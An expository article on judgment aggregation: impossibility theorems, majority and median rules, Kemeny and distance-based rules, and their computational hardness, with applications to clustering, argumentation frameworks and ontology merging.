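Some constraints are much easier to preserve. Reflexivity requires an arrow from every point to itself. Any unanimous rule preserves it, because every agent's graph contains those arrows. Any grounded rule preserves the opposite constraint, which forbids such arrows. Symmetry requires every arrow to be matched by one in the other direction, as in a network of friendships. The same agents then support both arrows, so any neutral rule accepts both or neither.

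Endriss and Grandi classify these and other common constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning | Contagious? | Implicative? | Disjunctive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Every point has an arrow to itself | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Every arrow has a partner in the other direction | No | No | No |
| Seriality | Every point has at least one outgoing arrow | No | No | Yes |
| Completeness | At least one arrow links any two points | No | No | Yes |
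| Transitivity | Arrows from x to y and from y to z require one from x to z | Yes | Yes | No |
| Connectedness | If x has arrows to y and z, at least one arrow links y and z | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like "p or q or r", seriality can fail under majority voting, but requiring it does not force the rule to be a dictatorship. A rule that accepts every arrow submitted by at least one agent preserves seriality.

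Rankings are transitive and complete, and these two properties together have all three features. Connectedness has all three by itself, so only a dictatorship can preserve it. Endriss and Grandi nevertheless list it among the constraints that majority voting preserves when the number of agents is odd. That can't be right, and the clause test confirms the error, because connectedness requires clauses with four literals.

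When constraints apply together, we also have to check that they allow agents to disagree. Symmetry, transitivity and completeness have all three features between them, but only the graph with every possible arrow satisfies them all. Every agent must therefore submit that graph, and any unanimous rule will return it.

Endriss and Grandi chose conditions that are easy to check rather than the most general ones. Dietrich and List (2011) note in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that theorists know which sets of yes/no propositions allow an Arrow-style rule without a dictator.

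### Issues with many possible answers

An expert estimating GDP has far more than two possible answers. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove a theorem about six conditions that applies to issues with any number of possible values.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universality | The rule accepts every profile of consistent inputs |
| Collective rationality | The result is consistent |
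| Anonymity | Swapping inputs between agents does not change the result |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the agents divide between two full sets of answers and one set wins, the other would win if the two camps swapped answers |
| Issuewise independence | The group's answer on an issue depends only on the agents' answers on that issue |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If an agent adopts the group's result as his or her own input, the result does not change |

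No rule satisfies all six if the problem is "non-simple", meaning that at least one of its critical families, or minimal contradictions, involves three or more issues. The GDP panel's problem is non-simple because productivity of 106 thousand euros, employment of 26 million and GDP of 2,900 billion can't all be right, but any two can. By contrast, forecasting a day's lowest and highest temperatures is a simple problem, since the only constraint is that the low can't exceed the high. With an odd number of forecasters, the median low never exceeds the median high.

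Unanimity follows from the listed conditions. If the agents in any profile adopt the group's result one at a time, that result stays the same by reinforcement monotonicity. The group therefore accepts at least one set of answers when everybody submits it. Pairwise neutrality extends this to every other consistent set.

Arrow derived dictatorship without assuming anonymity or neutrality. Dietrich and List assume both, so their theorem doesn't show which unequal rules remain possible. But it requires much weaker connections between the issues. A single contradiction among three issues is enough, whereas Arrow's proof uses constraints that link every comparison to every other. The contract case is therefore non-simple too. The theorem doesn't apply to the court that requires unanimity for each finding against the defendant, because that rule violates pairwise neutrality.

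Dictatorships, issue-by-issue medians and distance-based rules each violate only one of the six conditions when the number of agents is odd. Plurality over whole sets of answers also violates only one, independence.

The average violates reinforcement monotonicity. If four experts estimate 10, 10, 20 and 20, the average is 15. If one of the experts who said 10 changes to 15, the average rises to 16.25. This is the only one of the six conditions that the average violates when the constraints only involve addition, which averages preserve. Averages of probabilities also violate this condition, so the theorem does not rule them out.

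### Judgments about what must be true

Dictatorship can arise even when agents judge what must or may be true instead of what is true, though we might expect fewer contradictions among such judgments. Nagai and Ono show this for a case where every proposition is built from a single statement p by adding "must" one or more times, such as "must p" and "must must p". In modal logic, "must p" means that p holds in every situation that is possible from the current one. Repeating "must" can change the meaning, because different situations may be possible from different starting points.

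One of their examples has ten situations, numbered 0 to 9 and arranged in a circle. Each proposition amounts to the claim that p holds in four consecutive situations. If p holds in situations 9, 0, 1 and 2, and also in 2, 3, 4 and 5, then it must hold in 0, 1, 2 and 3. This is a three-literal clause of the same form as the law of contract. Similar overlaps connect all ten propositions, and Nagai and Ono prove that any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection alike is a dictatorship.

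This result depends on treating acceptance and rejection equally, as it did for the court. Without that requirement, a group can always be consistent by accepting each proposition only when all its members do and rejecting it otherwise.

### Should the GDP estimate ignore productivity and employment?

Independence is one of the easiest conditions to question. Dietrich and List themselves ask why the group's estimate of GDP should depend only on the experts' GDP estimates, when their views on productivity and employment seem relevant too. Suppose the three experts had reached the same GDP estimates as before by different routes:

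| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 29 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 117 | 29 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 29 | 2,900 |

Median productivity is still 106 thousand euros, but median employment has risen from 26 million to 29 million. If the panel adopts these medians, its GDP estimate must be 3,074 billion euros to be consistent, not 2,756 billion as in the original example. Independence requires the same GDP estimate in both cases, because no expert's GDP estimate has changed. So a panel that uses medians for productivity and employment can't always be consistent if it ignores those two columns when it estimates GDP.

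The panel could still keep independence by taking the geometric average of each column. In the original example, that gives productivity of about 102.3 thousand euros, employment of about 29.4 million and GDP of about 3,004 billion euros, which satisfy the equation apart from rounding. This method violates only reinforcement monotonicity, which Dietrich and List also consider open to question. However, it would not preserve sums.

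Dietrich proposes a weaker form of independence, in which the group's judgment on a proposition may depend on the agents' judgments about any proposition relevant to it. The group has to specify which propositions are relevant to which. In the contract case, validity and breach could both be relevant to liability. For estimates and grades, some weakening of this kind is hard to avoid. If we treat "Smith is good" and "Smith is excellent", said of a politician, as separate yes/no propositions, strict independence prevents the group from deciding whether Smith's median grade is "good", because that depends on how many agents gave each of the other grades. Dietrich and List's issuewise condition avoids this problem because it treats the whole grade as one issue.

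Dietrich finds that the weaker condition permits more rules but does not remove the impossibility in general. For example, when ties are allowed, Arrow's version of independence already lets the group's judgment on whether Alice is at least as good as Bob depend on individuals' judgments about whether Bob is at least as good as Alice, and Arrow's theorem still holds.

There are also reasons to keep independence where possible. Endriss and Grandi value it because it makes aggregation much simpler to compute and understand. Dietrich and List value it mainly because, without it, an agent can sometimes shift the group's answer on one issue by misreporting a view on another.

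## What can a group give up to reach a consistent result?

When issues are connected in the ways these theorems describe, a group must give up at least one of the conditions. Dictatorship gives up anonymity, and few groups would accept that. Dietrich and List also consider universality, collective rationality and pairwise neutrality hard to drop. Most of the rules that follow give up independence instead. Others either work only when agents disagree in an orderly way or leave some questions unanswered.

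### Deciding issues together

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, argue against deciding each issue separately. Their example, restated for a publisher, has six editors who check a book with five chapters. Each editor judges whether each chapter is free of errors and whether the book contains any error.

Suppose all six think the book contains an error. Two blame Chapter 1, and the other four each blame a different one of the remaining chapters. A majority then thinks each chapter is correct, which contradicts the unanimous view that the book contains an error. Only four people think Chapter 1 is correct, compared with five for each of the others, so the obvious solution is to blame Chapter 1.

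Now suppose that the two editors who blamed Chapter 1 find errors in every chapter, and the other four find none. The majority view that the whole book is free of errors is consistent, so there is no reason to reject Chapter 1. But the same four editors support Chapter 1 in both cases, so a rule that satisfies independence can't reject it in the first case and accept it in the second, even though both verdicts are sensible.

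A distance-based rule can, because it compares complete results. The council with enough money for only two of its three projects shows how. Endriss gives these votes:

| | School | Festival | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Councillor 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Councillor 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Councillor 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Councillor 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five councillors cast 15 votes in total. For each affordable outcome, we can count how many of those votes it matches. For example, funding the school matches four votes, and not funding it matches one.

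| Outcome | School | Festival | Car park | Total agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and festival (1,1,0) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| School and car park (1,0,1) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| School only (1,0,0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Festival and car park (0,1,1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Festival only (0,1,0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Car park only (0,0,1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing (0,0,0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Two outcomes tie with 9 agreements out of 15, so the council needs some way to choose between them. Endriss suggests that it might prefer the school and the car park, because Councillor 2 disagrees with every part of the other option. (Real budget votes are more complicated, since projects have different prices.)

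The council could instead count how many majority decisions each outcome respects, regardless of the size of each majority. All three pairs would then tie, because each respects two of the three majorities. Counting individual votes rules out the pair made up of the festival and the car park, because it overrides the school's 4–1 majority, while each of the other pairs overrides only a 3–2 majority.

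### The Kemeny rule

The hiring committee's distance-based rule is the Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959. It returns a ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the submitted rankings, where a disagreement is a pair of candidates ordered differently. Under certain assumptions about voters' errors, this ranking is also the most likely to be the true one. Similar rules can merge conflicting sets of logical beliefs.

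*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes an equivalent way to find the Kemeny rule's result. For each pair of candidates, the margin is the number of voters on the larger side minus the number on the smaller side. A ranking's score is the sum of the margins of the majorities it overrides, and the ranking with the lowest score wins. If the majorities form a consistent ranking, that ranking overrides none of them and scores zero, so the Kemeny rule returns it.

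Suppose four voters submit Alice–Bob–Carol, three submit Bob–Carol–Alice and two submit Carol–Alice–Bob. Alice beats Bob 6–3, Bob beats Carol 7–2, and Carol beats Alice 5–4. These majorities form a cycle, and the Kemeny rule breaks it by overriding the narrowest one, Carol's one-vote win over Alice. The resulting ranking is Alice–Bob–Carol, which puts Alice above Carol because of how people voted on the other two pairs.

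The result also depends on the type of output the group wants. Suppose three voters submit Alice–Bob–Carol and two submit Bob–Carol–Alice. The Kemeny ranking is Alice–Bob–Carol, so Alice comes first. Endriss shows that if the group wants only a winner, with everyone else tied, maximising agreement gives the Borda rule instead. Under this rule, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate. Alice gets six points, Bob seven and Carol two, so Bob wins.

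### Accepting items in order of support

A group can also accept the judgment with the most support, then the next, and so on, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. For rankings, this is Nicolaus Tideman's ranked-pairs rule. In the nine-voter example, the group accepts Bob above Carol, then Alice above Bob, and skips Carol above Alice, which gives the same result as the Kemeny rule.

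The two methods can differ sharply on other kinds of judgments. Everaere and colleagues give an example in which a distance-based rule rejects something everybody accepts. Suppose three advisers all agree that money is tight. They also judge three claims about each of four departments: that it will get a new building, that it will get new staff, and that it can't get both if money is tight. An adviser who thinks money is tight can accept at most two of these claims. For each department, the advisers each reject a different claim, so every claim has two supporters.

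If the group accepts that money is tight, it agrees with all three advisers on that point but must reject one claim in each department. Its total is 3 + 4 × (2 + 2 + 1) = 23 agreements. If it denies that money is tight, it can accept all twelve other claims, for a total of 4 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 24 agreements. Under the distance-based rule, the group therefore denies that money is tight, the only claim on which all three advisers agree.

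A rule that accepts judgments in order of support would start with the unanimous one, so it would never overrule a judgment that all three advisers share. However, it would respect fewer of their individual judgments overall. The Kemeny rule never overrules a unanimous preference when voters submit rankings without ties. If a result put Bob above Alice when every voter preferred Alice, swapping the two would always reduce the number of disagreements with the voters' rankings.

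### Premises and conclusions

Under a premise-based rule, the group votes on some basic issues, the premises, and works out the rest from the results. Under a conclusion-based rule, it votes only on the final question. In the contract case, the group finds the defendant liable under the first rule but not under the second. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, notes that much of the legal literature discusses when courts should use each procedure.

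Each rule has a weakness. A conclusion-based rule gives a verdict without reasons. The court could not give reasons that a majority accepts, since most judges think the contract was valid and most think the defendant breached it. A premise-based rule can go against everyone's conclusion. It would make the employee-owned company give up its pay rise, although all three workers oppose this.

Maximising agreement also leaves the contract case unsettled, because the three judges' sets of findings tie. Each set agrees with five of the judges' nine findings. The only other consistent outcome, which rejects all three statements, agrees with four.

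The premise-based approach also works for numbers. Dietrich and List suggest taking the median of each premise and calculating the other quantities from those medians. In the original GDP example, the result depends on which two quantities the panel treats as premises:

| Premises | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and employment | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
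| Employment and GDP | 111.5 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Productivity and GDP | 106 | 27.4 | 2,900 |

All three results are consistent, apart from rounding. The panel can't use the definition of GDP per worker to choose among them, because any two of the quantities determine the third.

The climate panel has the same problem. Whichever two majority views it takes as premises, it must override the third. If it starts from the high concentration and the link, it must conclude that the ocean will be ice-free. If it starts from the high concentration and the surviving ice, it must reject the link. If it starts from the link and the surviving ice, it must reject the high concentration.

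The law often makes clear which findings are reasons and which is the verdict. Dietrich and List warn that this distinction may not exist in a complex system such as the economy or the climate. For example, warming melts sea ice, and the open water left behind absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming, so neither the warming nor the melting is simply the premise from which the other follows.

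### When disagreement is orderly

A group can keep independence if it gives up universality, the requirement that a rule work for every profile of consistent inputs. Majority voting and issue-by-issue medians then give consistent results as long as the agents' views are aligned in certain ways.

The best-known condition is single-peaked preferences, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if we can arrange the options on a line so that every voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. People choosing the temperature of a swimming pool may well have preferences like this. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking. If we order the voters by where their favourites fall on the line, the middle voter's favourite ranks first.

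The voters in the Alice, Bob and Carol cycle don't have single-peaked preferences. If they did, nobody would rank the candidate in the middle of the line last, but each candidate is last for one voter.

The majority's ranking does not have to match any single voter's. Suppose three swimmers rank four temperatures, in °C:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer 1 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
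| Swimmer 2 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 30 |
| Swimmer 3 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Majority | 26 | 28 | 24 | 30 |

Swimmer 1's favourite, 26°C, is the middle of the three swimmers' favourites, and the majority ranks it first. But the other two swimmers prefer 24°C to 30°C, so the majority disagrees with Swimmer 1 about which temperature ranks last.

Unidimensional alignment, a condition that List proposed in 2003, goes further. It lines up the agents instead of the options. A profile of yes/no judgments is aligned if we can arrange the agents from left to right so that, on each issue, everybody who says yes is on one side and everybody who says no is on the other. The "yes" side can change from issue to issue. Suppose the climate experts had these views:

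| | High concentration (p) | Link (if p then q) | Ice-free ocean (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Expert 2 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expert 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The majority view is the same as Expert 2's. With an odd number of aligned agents, the majority always agrees with the middle agent on every issue. The larger camp on each issue starts at one end of the line and includes more than half of the agents, so it must include the middle one. Since the middle agent's view is consistent, the group's view is too.

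For numbers, Dietrich and List use a condition called comonotonicity. It requires that, for any two agents, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every issue. This might happen if the GDP experts differed only in how optimistic they were:

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Expert 2 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
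| Expert 3 | 110 | 30 | 3,300 |

Expert 2 has the middle estimate on every issue, so the medians are Expert 2's estimates and satisfy the equation. In the original example, one expert had the middle estimates for productivity and employment but the lowest for GDP.

Medians also work if estimates of some quantities rise from left to right and estimates of others fall, because the same agent is in the middle either way. Other choices, such as the second-lowest of five estimates, require comonotonicity. Otherwise, the second-lowest estimates of productivity and employment could come from different experts.

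Broad agreement can also prevent cycles. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, uses the fact that if more than two-thirds of voters agree on every pair of candidates, the majorities form a consistent ranking. In a cycle of three candidates, each of the three majorities would leave out less than a third of the voters, so at least one voter would belong to all three. That voter's own ranking would have to contain the cycle, which is impossible. Longer cycles can't occur either, because when every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

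A group usually can't know in advance that its members will disagree in one of these ways, so it still needs a rule for other kinds of disagreement. The Kemeny rule already covers both cases, and it returns the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent.

### Leaving questions open

Completeness requires the group to answer every question. Everaere and colleagues object that this can force a group to go beyond the available evidence. If four people accept a statement and four reject it, the votes favour neither answer, so the group can choose one only by treating people or answers unequally.

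A supermajority rule accepts an answer only if its support exceeds some threshold, and otherwise leaves the question open. To prevent three answers from contradicting one another, the threshold must be at least two-thirds, for the same reason as in Madarasi's case. With the original three climate experts, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so the panel takes no position on anything.

A larger panel might accept two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Suppose five of nine experts accept all three climate statements, two accept only the high concentration, and two accept only the link. The high concentration and the link each have seven supporters, enough to pass, but an ice-free ocean has only five, so the panel takes no position on it. The panel's report is consistent, but it leaves out a conclusion that any reader can draw from it.

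Ruling out longer contradictions requires a higher threshold. Suppose four voters submit the rankings Alice–Bob–Carol–Dan, Bob–Carol–Dan–Alice, Carol–Dan–Alice–Bob and Dan–Alice–Bob–Carol. Three of the four put Alice above Bob, three put Bob above Carol, three put Carol above Dan and three put Dan above Alice. All four comparisons pass a two-thirds threshold and form a cycle, while Alice against Carol and Bob against Dan remain undecided. In general, requiring more than (k − 1)/k support rules out contradictions among up to k answers. A committee that ranks 20 candidates would therefore need more than 95% support for each comparison to be sure of avoiding a cycle.

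If the group also insists on accepting everything that follows from its views, it has fewer options. Dietrich and List (2009) describe oligarchies as one solution in *The problem of constrained judgment aggregation*. As with rankings, an oligarchy that includes every member leaves much undecided.

The same paper considers weakening the constraint. If a valid contract and a breach were necessary for liability but not sufficient, the court could accept both and still find the defendant not liable. A court can't change the law to fit its votes, but a group that sets its own rules might decide that it had required too much consistency.

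### How hard is it to find a Kemeny ranking?

The Kemeny rule is also hard to use in practice because it chooses among all possible rankings of the candidates. Ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and 20 in about 2.4 quintillion (2.4 × 10¹⁸). Endriss points out that the Borda rule, which also maximises agreement, is much easier to use because with 20 candidates there are only 20 possible winners to compare.

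Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. A method that could do this quickly in every case, without checking every ranking, would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The problem is hard even with very few voters, which matters when a website merges long lists of pages from a few search engines. In 2001, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that it was NP-hard with four voters or any larger even number, and asked whether the same was true with three. Peters published a proof that it is in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the argument after about four hours of work, building on its own earlier proof for five voters. Peters simplified the argument with the help of AI models, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean confirms that it is correct. Madarasi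 proved the same result independently.

Peters starts from a problem known to be hard, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The proof turns each point into a set of candidates with two equally good internal orders, one for each group. It turns each link into two more candidates, who cause fewer disagreements if the link's ends are in different groups. Anyone who could quickly find the best ranking could therefore quickly find the best division of the network.

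The result for three voters extends to every larger odd number, because adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings doesn't change any margin. The problem is easy for one voter, whose ranking is the answer, and for two voters, where either ranking is optimal. It is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters above two.

Madarasi also showed that checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal can be hard, even with three voters. A losing candidate could show that the ranking isn't optimal by finding a better one, but there may be no quick way to find one or to confirm that none exists.

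These results concern the worst cases, and many real ones are much easier. A computer can check all 3.6 million rankings of ten candidates. For larger problems, solvers usually give each pair of candidates a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on which one ranks higher, and add constraints that forbid cycles of three. For 100 candidates, this takes 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) reports that the running times of general commercial solvers quickly become unreasonable and very unstable once there are about 100 candidates.

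Solvers are much faster if we can settle some comparisons in advance. For example, if every candidate in one set beats every candidate outside it, all Kemeny rankings put that set at the top. If 100 candidates split into ten such layers of ten, a solver can rank each layer separately.

When this isn't enough, a group can use an approximation. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) compares several fast methods. The footrule method minimises the total difference between candidates' positions in the result and their positions in the voters' rankings. Its result never has more than twice as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. The Copeland method ranks candidates by how many others they beat, and its result never has more than four times as many disagreements as the Kemeny ranking. But if one candidate beats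 all the others, the Copeland method always ranks that candidate first, which the footrule method may not do.

Such guarantees can mean very little. In Madarasi's hard cases, three voters split 2–1 on every pair of candidates. Any ranking therefore disagrees with one or two voters on each pair, so even a random ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the best one. Tests on actual profiles are more informative. Phung and Hamel also tried dividing the candidates into small blocks, using comparisons that were probably but not certainly right, and then ranking each block exactly. This produced a true Kemeny ranking in a significant share of their test cases.

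## What changes for clusterings, argument maps and ontologies?

A group may also need to agree on how to sort items into clusters, on which arguments defeat which others, or on a set of general statements about a subject. Majority voting can fail for all three, but the rules that still work differ among them.

### Clusterings

A clustering divides items into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one group. Doctors might cluster patients by symptoms, for example. The agents here are algorithms, which often cluster the same data differently. There is usually no agreed definition of a correct answer, so researchers look for a compromise, called a consensus clustering.

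We can write a clustering as a set of yes/no answers to whether each pair of items is in the same cluster. The answers must be transitive, so if a is with b and b is with c, then a is with c.

| | a with b? | b with c? | a with c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1: {a, b}, {c} | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithm 2: {a}, {b, c} | No | Yes | No |
| Algorithm 3: {a, b, c} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

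The majority's answers don't form a clustering. Adding the links that transitivity requires would produce one, here by putting all three items together, but this method can join items that every algorithm keeps apart. Suppose three algorithms return {a}, {b, c, d}; {a, b}, {c, d}; and {a, b, c}, {d}. Majorities join a with b, b with c, and c with d, so transitivity puts a with d, although no algorithm does.

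Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1986 that, with three or more items, any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that always returns a clustering is an oligarchy. Endriss and Grandi derive this from their theorem on graphs. As with rankings, the main step is to show that the overlap of two winning coalitions is also a winning coalition. If one coalition puts a and b in the same cluster and the other puts b and c in the same cluster, the group must put a and c together, even when only the agents in both coalitions do.

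The only oligarchy that treats agents equally includes all of them. It joins two items only if every input does, so its output is the intersection of the inputs. The result is always a clustering, because if every input joins a with b and b with c, every input also joins a with c. An extra input can split clusters but never merge them. In the example, the intersection puts each item in its own cluster, a result that none of the algorithms proposed. If 20 algorithms each put two similar items together 95% of the time, with independent errors, the intersection keeps them together only about 36% of the time.

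A clustering that separates every item is rarely useful. Endriss and Grandi conclude that if neither the agents nor the group may choose it, only dictatorships remain. If some agents join only a with b and everyone else joins only b with c, the group has to accept one of these pairs, so one of the two camps must be a winning coalition. They state the result for three or more items, but it needs at least four. With exactly three items and three agents, the group could join each pair that an odd number of agents join, which is not a dictatorship. Every permitted clustering joins either one pair or all three, and this rule always returns another such clustering. The rule is strange, though, because a pair accepted with one supporter is rejected if it gains a second.

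A common approach to consensus clustering gives up independence and minimises the number of pairwise disagreements with the inputs, as the Kemeny rule does for rankings. In the three-item example, each algorithm's own clustering has four disagreements in total, the intersection (which separates all the items) has five, and {a, c}, {b} has six, so the three inputs tie for best. Finding the best clustering is NP-hard in general, and there are about 52 trillion ways to cluster 20 items.

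Returning the input that has the fewest disagreements with the others takes less computation. That input never has more than twice the minimum number of disagreements, and it always meets the constraint because every input does. Endriss and Grandi call rules that always return one of the inputs representative-voter rules. They need not be dictatorships, since the chosen agent can change between profiles.

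### Argument maps

People often argue before they vote, and they may disagree about whether one argument undermines another. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple model of such debates, called an abstract argumentation framework. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of attacks, each from one argument to another. The model leaves out the arguments' content and the reasons for the attacks.

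There are several definitions of which arguments to accept. The most cautious first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then adds every argument that the accepted ones defend by attacking all its attackers, and repeats this step until there is nothing to add.

Suppose three residents debate whether to close a street to cars. One argument for closing it is that the area will be quieter ("quiet"). A possible objection is that drivers will use the next street instead ("detour"). There are two possible replies to the objection: that drivers will switch to the bus ("bus"), and that the next street is closing too ("barrier"). The residents disagree about which attacks are justified:

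| | Detour attacks quiet? | Bus attacks detour? | Barrier attacks detour? | Is "quiet" acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resident 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | No | No |

All three residents accept "quiet", but in the majority's map another argument attacks it and nothing defends it. The pattern of attacks comes from a proof in Chen and Endriss's *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation* (2019), a study of which shared conclusions survive aggregation.

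The nomination rule, which accepts an attack if at least one agent does, solves the problem in this example. It accepts all three attacks, so the two replies defend "quiet". More generally, it preserves admissibility. A set of arguments is admissible if its members don't attack one another and the set defends each of them. Suppose every agent considers a set admissible. If the result contains an attack on a member of the set, some agent submitted that attack. That agent must also have submitted a counterattack from within the set, which the rule accepts too.

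But the nomination rule does not always preserve the acceptability of a single argument. Suppose Resident 1 has the same view as before, and the only other resident thinks "detour" refutes "bus" but has no bearing on "quiet". Both residents accept "quiet". In the combined map, "bus" and "detour" attack each other, so the cautious method accepts neither, and "quiet" loses its defence.

Chen and Endriss proved the following results for independent rules that are also unanimous and grounded:

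| What all the agents agree on | Rules that preserve the agreement |
|---|---|
| No member of a given set attacks another | All of them |
| A given set is admissible | The nomination rule, and no other rule that is anonymous and monotonic |
| A given set is stable: its members don't attack one another, and it attacks every argument outside it | The nomination rule, possibly among others |
| At least one argument has no attackers | Among neutral rules, those that give some agent a veto |
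| The attacks contain no cycles | Among neutral rules, those that give some agent a veto |
| A given argument is acceptable | Only dictatorships |
| Every maximal admissible set is stable (coherence) | Only dictatorships |

A rule is monotonic if extra support for an accepted attack never leads the group to reject it. The results about admissibility and dictatorship require at least four arguments. The result for a single argument holds for all six definitions of acceptability that Chen and Endriss considered.

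A veto is needed when there are at least as many arguments as agents. Five agents could then each submit four of the five attacks in a cycle, each leaving out a different one. Every attack would have four supporters out of five, so only a rule that requires unanimity or gives someone a veto can avoid the cycle. A veto works because the result contains only attacks that the veto holder submitted, and those contain no cycle. With fewer arguments than agents, a high threshold can be enough. For example, nine agents debating four arguments can avoid cycles by requiring seven votes for each attack.

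Coherence is a weaker requirement than having no cycles, but it is harder to preserve, because deleting attacks can destroy coherence but cannot create a cycle. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks A, and D attacks A. The only maximal admissible set is {B, D}, which attacks both A and C and is therefore stable. Deleting D's attack on A leaves {D} as the only maximal admissible set, and it is not stable because it attacks nothing.

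All these results assume independence. A representative-voter rule preserves every property in the table because its result is a map that one agent submitted, but that map may include attacks that no other agent accepts. Chen and Endriss mention distance-based rules as another option. *Collective Argumentation* (2021) extends the same approach to maps in which arguments can support as well as attack one another.

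### Ontologies

An ontology consists of logical statements called axioms. Endriss noted in 2020 that research on merging ontologies usually dealt with only two at a time, although software might eventually need to combine many small ones found online.

Porello, Troquard and colleagues (2018) give an example with three voters and 11 possible axioms in *Two Approaches to Ontology Aggregation Based on Axiom Weakening*. Three of the axioms cause trouble:

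| | Switzerland raises wages | Switzerland raises welfare | Countries that raise welfare don't raise wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Includes | Includes | Omits |
| Voter 2 | Omits | Includes | Includes |
| Voter 3 | Includes | Omits | Includes |
| Majority | Includes | Includes | Includes |

The majority's ontology is inconsistent, even though each voter's is consistent. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that relied on this ontology could derive any answer. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but none of the 11 axioms has all three voters' support, so the group's ontology would be empty.

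Porello and colleagues weaken one of the three axioms instead of deleting one. They first ask each voter to rank all 11 axioms by importance, and use these rankings to choose a consistent reference ontology. Two voters rank the claim about Swiss welfare first, and the third ranks the claim about Swiss wages first. The reference ontology therefore keeps both claims and leaves out the axiom that makes them incompatible. It also contains the axiom that countries raising wages have left-wing policies, so "has left-wing policies" is a more general description than "raises wages".

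The procedure then picks one of the three conflicting axioms at random. If it picks "Switzerland raises wages", it can replace this with the weaker "Switzerland has left-wing policies", and the contradiction disappears. The reference ontology only guides the weakening, so the final ontology still includes the axiom that countries that raise welfare don't raise wages. If a contradiction remains, the procedure repeats the step. It always ends, because repeated weakening eventually makes any axiom trivially true.

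In this example, weakening achieves no more than deletion would. The majority also accepts that countries that raise welfare have left-wing policies, so the new axiom already follows from the claim about Swiss welfare. *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms* (2018) gives an example where weakening keeps more than deletion. Suppose one axiom states that every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at one, and another that everyone enrolled at a university is a student. Together they imply that all professors are students. Deleting the first axiom would remove this error but also the fact that universities employ professors. Weakening the axiom to "every professor is employed by a university" keeps that fact.

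Troquard, Confalonieri and colleagues introduced the method in *Repairing Ontologies via Axiom Weakening* (2017) and found that it preserved significantly more of the original knowledge in real ontologies than deleting axioms did. Porello and colleagues then tested it with simulated groups. They made 250 inconsistent versions of each of seven ontologies from BioPortal, a collection of biomedical ontologies, by adding random axioms. They compared voting followed by weakening with a procedure in which agents take turns adding their favourite axiom, weakening it first if it would cause a contradiction.

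On average, voting preserved 88–91% of what an agent's own ontology contained or implied, and turn-taking preserved 90–94%. On a stricter measure, which also penalises results that go beyond the agent's own ontology, voting scored 76–80% and turn-taking 64–73%. Turn-taking includes some version of every axiom that anyone proposes, whereas under voting a majority can keep an axiom out. Both methods generally did better than deleting random axioms or requiring unanimity. The agents' priorities were random, though, and real experts may disagree in more systematic ways.

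### When there is no middle ground

Weakening can also help people with opposing preferences find something they can all accept. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) uses examples based on the Moral Machine Experiment, which asked people whom to save in a car accident. Suppose one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another has the opposite preference. If saving more is never worse, the first person must also consider saving the one adult and four children at least as good as saving the two adults and three children without the dogs. The second person could agree, since they may have preferred the other group only because it included the dogs.

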